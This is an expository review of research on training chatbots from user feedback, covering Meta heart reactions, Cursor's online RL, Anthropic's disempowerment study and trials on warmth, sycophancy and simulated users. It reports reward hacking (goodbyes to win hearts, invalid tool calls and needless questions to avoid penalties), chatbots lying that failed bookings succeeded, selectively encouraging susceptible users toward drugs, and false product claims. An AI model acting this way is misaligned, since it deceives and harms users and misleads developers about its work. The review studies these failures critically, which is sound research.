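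OpenAI's publications use different measures for business customers and individual users. *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises businesses to judge AI by "work accomplished" instead of the older measures of active users and renewed licenses. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individuals use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, which is evidence of continued use.

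The figures OpenAI has published on limiting use are about teenagers. In August 2026 it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them, which includes features to promote healthy use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) summarizes the company's first report on teenage users, from October. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

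OpenAI presents this last figure as a sign that its measures work, but some of those conversations may have ended soon without the reminder. If 40% of equally long conversations would have stopped within five minutes anyway, the reminder accounts for less than ten percentage points. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group, but that would measure time spent, not whether the teenagers were better off.

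### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published the most detailed account of a chatbot trained on live reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart emoji, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used the prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each.

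| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

The helpfulness weight was 0.7 and the safety weight 0.3 in all three versions. The trained chatbots became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship advice and casual company. They also became prone to ending conversations. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who typed only gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

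This is a clear case of reward hacking, but its effect was the opposite of the HH update's, which did too much to keep people talking. Whether a fast signal favors longer or shorter conversations depends on when people press the button.

Han and colleagues had checked their predictor against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained to get hearts. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. It also correctly predicted that the aggressive version would get the most hearts. So the predictor still predicted hearts after the chatbot was trained to get them, but hearts had become a weaker sign of a good reply.

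The evidence for using hearts as a proxy for retention was weak from the start. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent. Yet the aggressive version raised that share by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if the association were entirely causal, that would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%. If half of new users normally stay, an A/B test would need more than a billion users per group to detect that increase, based on the standard sample-size formula. Han and colleagues report no effect on retention from their live test.

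The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation does not account for repeated messages from the same people. Accounting for them would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

### Predicting engagement before a live test

More recent work at Meta uses a slower signal to judge models before anyone outside the company has used them. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user will start a new session within six hours. A new model answers 4,832 stored prompts, the classifier scores the answers, and the researchers subtract the current model's score. A formula combines this difference with three other features, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier, to predict the new model's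 effect on engagement over seven days.

The method was tested on 113 comparisons from eight experiments run after the formula was fixed. The live test found a significant effect in 68 of the comparisons.

| | Effects predicted with confidence | Correct | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 |
| Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 |

The remaining predictions were for comparisons in which the live test found no significant effect. When the two models came from different capability tiers, 53 of the classifier's 54 confident predictions had the wrong sign, counting an earlier batch of five experiments as well. The formula corrected this mainly by using the tier. Li and colleagues don't establish whether the errors came from the six-hour signal or from how the classifier handled unfamiliar models. The signal is a plausible cause, because a good answer may remove the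 need for a second visit that afternoon while making visits later in the week more likely.

For models in the same tier, the formula was only slightly better than the classifier alone, and the difference could be due to chance. Comparisons within a tier are more common, because Meta uses the method to choose among versions of one model during training and among system prompts. Li and colleagues say that engagement is not welfare and that a return within six hours may mean the first answer was useless. They recommend using the score to decide what to test, not what to launch. But a team that always live-tests the versions with the highest predicted engagement is still selecting for engagement, even if people make the final decision.

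### Code suggestions that users accept or ignore

Coding tools have a quick signal with a more practical meaning, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion at least intends to use it. Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever the user types or moves the cursor, and it has to decide whether to suggest anything at all. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

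0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making no suggestion when its estimated chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training uses a *policy gradient* method. The model varies its suggestions at random, and each update makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. The calculation is only correct for *on-policy* data, meaning data that the current version of the model produced. Cursor must therefore release each new version to users before the next update, and a full round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This gives developers a reason besides noise to prefer fast signals. To reward code that survives for 90 days using only on-policy data, they would have to leave the model unchanged for 90 days.

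The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changes, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303, so unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers get about as much help with fewer interruptions, but these figures don't show whether the accepted code was better.

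GitHub, whose Copilot also completes code, originally tried to maximize the acceptance rate of its suggestions. It found that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it added a second measure, the number of accepted characters that programmers keep. A later model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But counting characters favors long suggestions, and early in reinforcement learning the model wrote overlong completions with too many comments, so GitHub added limits and penalties. The training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub doesn't say that it also used live user reactions as rewards, so the case is better evidence about reward design than about user feedback.

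Other developers can now copy Cursor's approach. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that trains a completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then runs an A/B test to check whether the acceptance rate rose. Because the test uses the same measure as the reward, it can confirm that training raised the acceptance rate but would miss most kinds of reward hacking.

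### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who gives the instructions. Jackson and colleagues therefore added training on live use. In each cycle:

1. Cursor's software collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
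2. The training system adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
3. The new version takes a set of standard coding tests, to catch any serious decline.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and begins again.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of interactions. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

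In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stay in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the length of the test, the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit had to last to count. Faster responses might also reduce complaints even if the code doesn't improve.

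Cursor's coding model, Composer, must use a precise format when it asks to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid request, so these never received a negative reward. Valid attempts at hard tasks often did, which made them less likely, and Composer learned to produce invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid requests and counting them as failures.

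The other failure was that Composer could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking a clarifying question instead of writing code, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking another one. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline and changed the reward. Tab has much the same incentive, because showing nothing earns 0. That does little harm in Tab, where the programmer hasn't asked for a suggestion, but someone who has given Composer a task is waiting for the work.

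This failure can also raise the share of edits that last. Suppose that, in 100 requests, 80 are easy and 90% of those edits last, while 20 are risky and 40% last. In total, 80 of 100 edits last. If the agent asks a question instead of making an edit in half of the risky cases, 76 of 90 edits last. The rate rises from 80% to 84%, but users get four fewer lasting edits. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether their A/B test came before or after the fix.

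They argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users with work to do will object, and each hack then serves as a bug report. This is convincing for broken requests and needless questions, which annoy people within minutes, but less so for behavior that people enjoy, as the users in the HH test did, or for faults they can't yet see. For example, a model would be rewarded within the hour for code with a security hole that nobody finds for six months.

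### When the user returns after hours

Cursor's cycle depends on short tasks. If agents start working for hours between users' visits, as Jackson and colleagues expect, each judgment will better reflect whether the task succeeded than a reaction to a single edit does, provided that users check the result. But someone who returns to 2,000 new lines of code may only check that the program runs.

Longer tasks may also outlast Cursor's five-hour training cycle. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour and half take eight. Five hours after a release, many of the short tasks begun with that version have finished, but none of the long ones have. If Cursor trained then, it would learn only from short tasks, just as an advertising system that doesn't wait for later purchases learns only from the quickest buyers. To include the long tasks, Cursor would have to extend the cycle beyond eight hours or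 use data from earlier versions of the model. A longer cycle would slow improvement, while older data would increase the risk of over-optimization, which the five-hour cycle was meant to reduce. Jackson and colleagues say they are working to adapt their training to feedback from longer tasks, but have not described how.

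## Users' ratings now and their outcomes later

When users rate a chatbot's advice, they usually do so before trying it. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner can rate the reply within seconds but may need months to find out whether it was right. Researchers have studied this gap by searching real conversations for signs of regret, and by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and questioning them over several weeks.

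### Claude conversations that users rated

The largest observational study comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives and officials are plotting against them, call a user's partner "toxic", or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

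A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human labels, over 95% of its ratings were within one level, a loose standard on a four-level scale. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300, showed severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

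The researchers then ran the same classifiers on over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They also looked for *actualized* disempowerment, where the text shows signs that the harm had happened, such as a user reporting that they sent Claude's message and regretted it.

| What the conversation distorted | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that it happened |
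|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

This pattern suggests that people like such conversations until they act on them. But the low ratings in the last column partly result from the method. The researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and a user who writes "it wasn't me" about a message they sent is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for beliefs is more informative. Most users who had taken on false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, and they kept rating the conversations well. Collecting ratings later would not solve this problem, because users who haven't noticed a mistake have no reason to lower their ratings.

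The study can't show that the risky replies caused the high ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies. Suppose people who want reassurance give a thumbs-up 80% of the time whatever Claude writes, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. If most of the risky conversations involve people who want reassurance, those conversations will get above-average ratings even though Claude's replies don't affect the ratings. Sharma and colleagues also found higher ratings for risky conversations within each subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain the difference, but differences between users still could.

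Users also chose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic points out that people are more likely to rate those that stand out as very good or very bad. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they compared different conversations rather than one person's earlier and later opinions. Someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to that conversation to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualized harm, 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, are probably underestimates.

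How a company uses ratings determines whether high ratings for risky replies affect training. Developers commonly train a *preference model* to predict which of several replies people would prefer, then use its score as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

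The test used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If 40% of replies were disempowering (an invented figure), a preference model that always scored them below other replies would select one from a set of four only when all four were disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the time. With Anthropic's preference model, the share stayed about the same as N increased. The preference model therefore did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it also offered little protection against disempowering replies. The judging model was noisy, and random errors can hide a weak preference in either direction.

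### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the randomized comparison that Anthropic's data lack. It studied chatbots that try to form a bond with the user by joking, expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and showing an interest in the user's life. The researchers changed the behavior of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They multiplied the vector by five values from −1 to 1 to make versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Users can often persuade a chatbot to ignore a written instruction, but the vector's effect largely persisted when the researchers simulated such attempts.

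In the main trial, 1,996 UK adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or government policy. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation (0–100) | 11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points |
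| How helpful, average over the month | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

Ratings of how engaging the warm versions were fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people rating the cold versions as more engaging over time. A test with one conversation per person would also have shown the warm versions ahead, but by more than two and a half times as much as a month-long test.

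Users did not rate the warm versions as detectably more helpful, and this did not change over the month. The question a company asks its users may therefore matter as much as the timing. A developer who asked "Was this helpful?" would have had no reason to prefer the warm versions even on the first day, but one who asked how engaging the chatbot was would have preferred them all month.

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as it appealed to them less. Each week they became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with warmer versions, and most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Over the same month, they felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction. By their count, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot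 more while liking it less, and the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people. Some of these cases will be due to chance, because the classification counts any upward or downward trend, however slight.

A behavioral test gave a less clear result. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but the warm versions as a group did not get significantly more than the cold ones.

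The wellbeing questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of warmth on emotional health over a month ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely. This result compares one chatbot with another, so it can't show whether either was better than no chatbot. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than a separate group who had only one conversation, which suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between that group and the main trial.

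Users rated the moderately warm version, with the vector at 0.5, most engaging, and rated the warmest version lower. A system trained to be engaging would therefore probably become moderately warm, but users also became most attached at that level. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model with the vector at 0.28.

### Time spent with ChatGPT

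In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone who goes through a breakup in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot does no harm. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, much less than the people in crisis who talk to chatbots for hours.

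The differences between the assigned conditions were small and mixed. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness than text, with coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. These estimates adjust for time spent, but the assignment itself changed how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. If a voice made people lonelier by keeping them talking, the adjustment would remove that effect from the estimate.

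Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain the fall. A five-day Google DeepMind trial also shows how easily such trends can mislead. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information about them from a survey, or one that had no information about them. Whichever version people used, their opinions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because of repeated use. A company whose users felt closer to its chatbot after it launched a memory feature could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for an effect of the feature.

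Observational data are still better for studying rare events. Signs of actions that users regretted appeared in 0.018% of Claude conversations. At that rate, a trial with 2,000 people and 20 conversations each would contain about seven such cases, too few to compare chatbots. Claude's users were also making real decisions about their own lives, while trial participants often talk about topics from a list. Randomized trials are better at showing whether a chatbot's style causes common, moderate changes in how people feel.

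### After the flattering advice

Several experiments have varied sycophancy directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic version rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The researchers measured these intentions right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone failed to apologize.

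*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had none. Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

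This is the clearest example of a flattering chatbot that does well on immediate ratings but worse on a later outcome. However, the difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. They also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

Following advice is another signal that looks like success. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), UK adults discussed health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers asked about wellbeing right after the conversation and two weeks later, and found no improvement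 from the advice. Acting on advice takes more commitment than pressing a thumbs-up, but it is still only evidence that the user found the advice convincing.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the usual fears about sycophancy. In the study, 1,500 people worked on a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to push them apart.

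The likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still provide useful information. Participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, and people who expect flattery can allow for it. Extra sycophancy weakened the benefit, and participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Using these fast signals as rewards would therefore have discouraged extra sycophancy in this experiment.

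These results can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with a version that had its validating language removed, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flatters, with a more extreme one. Ratings may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall, as they did with warmth in the month-long trial. If so, training on ratings would tend to produce a moderately flattering chatbot, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered more than many users would accept. The subject of the conversation probably matters too. New facts can correct a stock forecast, but a person describing a quarrel supplies all the facts and may mainly want support.

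### Should a chatbot train on wellbeing?

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on users' long-term wellbeing. They accept immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding or summarizing, but think personal advice is different because people trust mentors and therapists partly for being willing to say unwelcome things.

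Their example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. There is nothing wrong with reassuring the user once that the other person is probably just busy. Repeating that reassurance for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation, but no rating of a single reply would penalize it.

They describe three kinds of reward that could capture this, in order of cost:

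- Score each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty or consider the other person's view.
- Train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its early part, and use the prediction as the reward. This is close to a surrogate index and would inherit its weaknesses.
- Ask users later about regret or clarity, and prefer whole conversations that led to better answers.

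One objection is that wellbeing is too hard to measure, and that collecting the data would require companies to monitor people's lives. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose short, voluntary follow-ups. They add that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. Their reply is a good argument for measuring wellbeing, but a weaker one for using it as a reward. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of daily conversations with very different chatbots produced no detectable difference in emotional health, and a reward has to distinguish between replies that differ far less than those chatbots did.

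A narrower question, such as "Are you glad you sent that message?", would be easier to connect to a particular reply, just as Spotify made its problem more manageable by following one show at a time. But voluntary answers can be misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users regret the advice they took. If 20% of the satisfied users answer the follow-up but only 10% of those with regrets do, the company gets 180 good reports and 10 bad ones, and estimates that about 5% of users have regrets when the true figure is 10%.

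Another objection is paternalism, since a chatbot that pushes people toward what is good for them has to judge what that is. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. The researchers admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

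Letting users choose also means that those who most need a challenge may not ask for one. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three chatbot styles, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them. The researchers doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough. However, their participants chose among unlabeled chatbots after three exchanges about a personal problem. Someone who decides calmly in advance, knowing what each mode does, might well pick the coach.

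Some people would change the product rather than the training, because product changes are quicker to make and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues reply that these changes would have to keep counteracting a model that has learned to seek approval.

The hardest problem is that users' own later regret, the least paternalistic measure of outcomes, has a serious gap. Using it as the reward leaves users as the judges of their own lives. But most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs had no regrets, so this reward would count their conversations as successes. It could even teach a chatbot to persuade people that their decisions had turned out well. To catch such cases, someone other than the user would have to judge what is true, and many users would object to a company doing that.

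## Simulated users and the dispute over training for long-term results

Companies would not have to wait to find out what users later regret if they could predict how users would react. Many researchers therefore train chatbots with *simulated users*, usually language models instructed to behave like a customer or a patient. A simulated customer can buy a television, discover that it lacks a feature and rate the shop's chatbot within seconds, without anyone losing money. Researchers can also return a simulated user to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different reply, which is impossible with a person.

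In principle, a simulation could produce months of outcomes in hours, but experiments so far have typically covered only a few messages or a single purchase.

### Approval from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated the users because repeated tests on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, since some conversations were about drugs or violence. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users for one or two turns, and training then made it more likely to give the replies they approved of.

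In one task, users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another task, users described an urge to steal or take drugs and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to give such replies, despite its safety training.

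The researchers designed these users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. In a more informative second version, only 2% of the users who described such urges were susceptible, and the model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart using background information about each user, even when that information didn't describe anyone as gullible.

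Harm to so few people is hard to find. An evaluator who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples, which in one case made up 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

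### Asking for the rating after the purchase

When users rate a chatbot's advice before trying it, the chatbot can influence how well they expect the advice to turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this influence by simulating the consequences before asking for the rating.

In the main task, a customer chooses among three products and needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see which products have it. A larger Llama model plays the customer, talks to two shops' chatbots and judges which served it better. In the standard version, it judges right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it first buys a product and learns whether that product has the feature.

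The researchers also calculated the customer's actual benefit, which is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. After training on immediate ratings, one model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but an average benefit of −0.71. Its responses often included false claims that products had certain features. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised average benefit to 0.18.

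The researchers then tested similarly trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Outcome for human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

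People's immediate ratings barely reflected the difference. This is good evidence that later ratings are better when customers find out the truth. But the setting made the truth easy to find out, because participants shopped for a requirement they had been given, chose from a short list of questions and learned at once whether the product met the requirement.

Customers don't always find out that a chatbot has misled them. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one and had no reason to complain, because it worked as promised. The benefit under the researchers' formula was 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. The researchers also tested a version of the simulation that revealed facts about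 the products the customer didn't buy, but real shoppers rarely get that information.

### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

A chatbot can also learn from how a conversation continues after each reply. Suppose someone asks for a program that splits a text file into words. A chatbot that writes the program immediately may have to guess whether to remove punctuation. If it asks first, that turn produces no program, so a reward based only on that reply would probably discourage the question.

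Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a simulated user continue the conversation several times from the same reply. The reward for the reply is the average, over these continuations, of

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity score.

The length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the size of the penalty, and another language model scores interactivity. Rewards that included later turns did better than rewards for the immediate reply alone, and the researchers found that two turns gave the best balance between benefit and computation.

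They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The best version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, up from 11.0% for the original model, and 13.0% of its code passed the tests, up from 9.3%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower with the trained model than with the original.

This reward handles clarifying questions better than the one Cursor originally used for its coding agent, because a question usually has to improve the rest of the conversation to raise the reward. But the interactivity score can still reward a question that isn't needed. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

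### Learning from what users write next

Real users also show what was wrong with a reply in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analyzed WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that users tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, in 26.5% of their messages, and expressed praise in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, users tried again with feedback in 83% of messages.

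Their first method asks the model to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using the feedback, then trains it to prefer the rewrite. The second summarizes a user's preferences from past conversations and uses a reward model to pick the reply that best fits them. The second method won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, and beat all the alternatives the researchers tried. The first raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated and only pointed out which step was wrong.

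A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down, but neither reveals faults that the user hasn't noticed. In the WildChat experiments, the researchers also kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from a Llama model, so some complaints were about replies that the training data no longer contained. They filtered out rewrites that scored worse than the reply they replaced, which should reduce this problem.

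### How closely simulated users resemble people

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten shopping scenarios with 30 participants each. The model's choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. The choice was also fairly simple, since each customer had one essential requirement.

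In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators by whether they produce assistants that people prefer. They trained the same small assistant with different simulated users, in conversations of up to five turns, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model beat the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that was itself trained on real WildChat messages won 58.1%.

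The assistant did earn higher rewards in conversations with the role-playing user, but those gains didn't carry over to people. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and write orderly messages, while real users skip steps and get frustrated. Making the role-playing model larger didn't help much. On a set of real requests, increasing its size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained version from 60.0% to 63.3%. The same change in the simulator trained on real messages raised it from 68.4% to 75.0%.

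These findings are hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which used a role-playing user and still produced an assistant that people liked better. The difference may come from CollabLLM's reward, which also measured task success and length, but nobody has tested this directly.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user writes a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before its next message. Using these ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judging model and took less than half the computation. The largest trained simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for a model of the same size that was only told to act like a user. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the reference ratings from the conversations, so this comparison partly measures agreement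 between two models.

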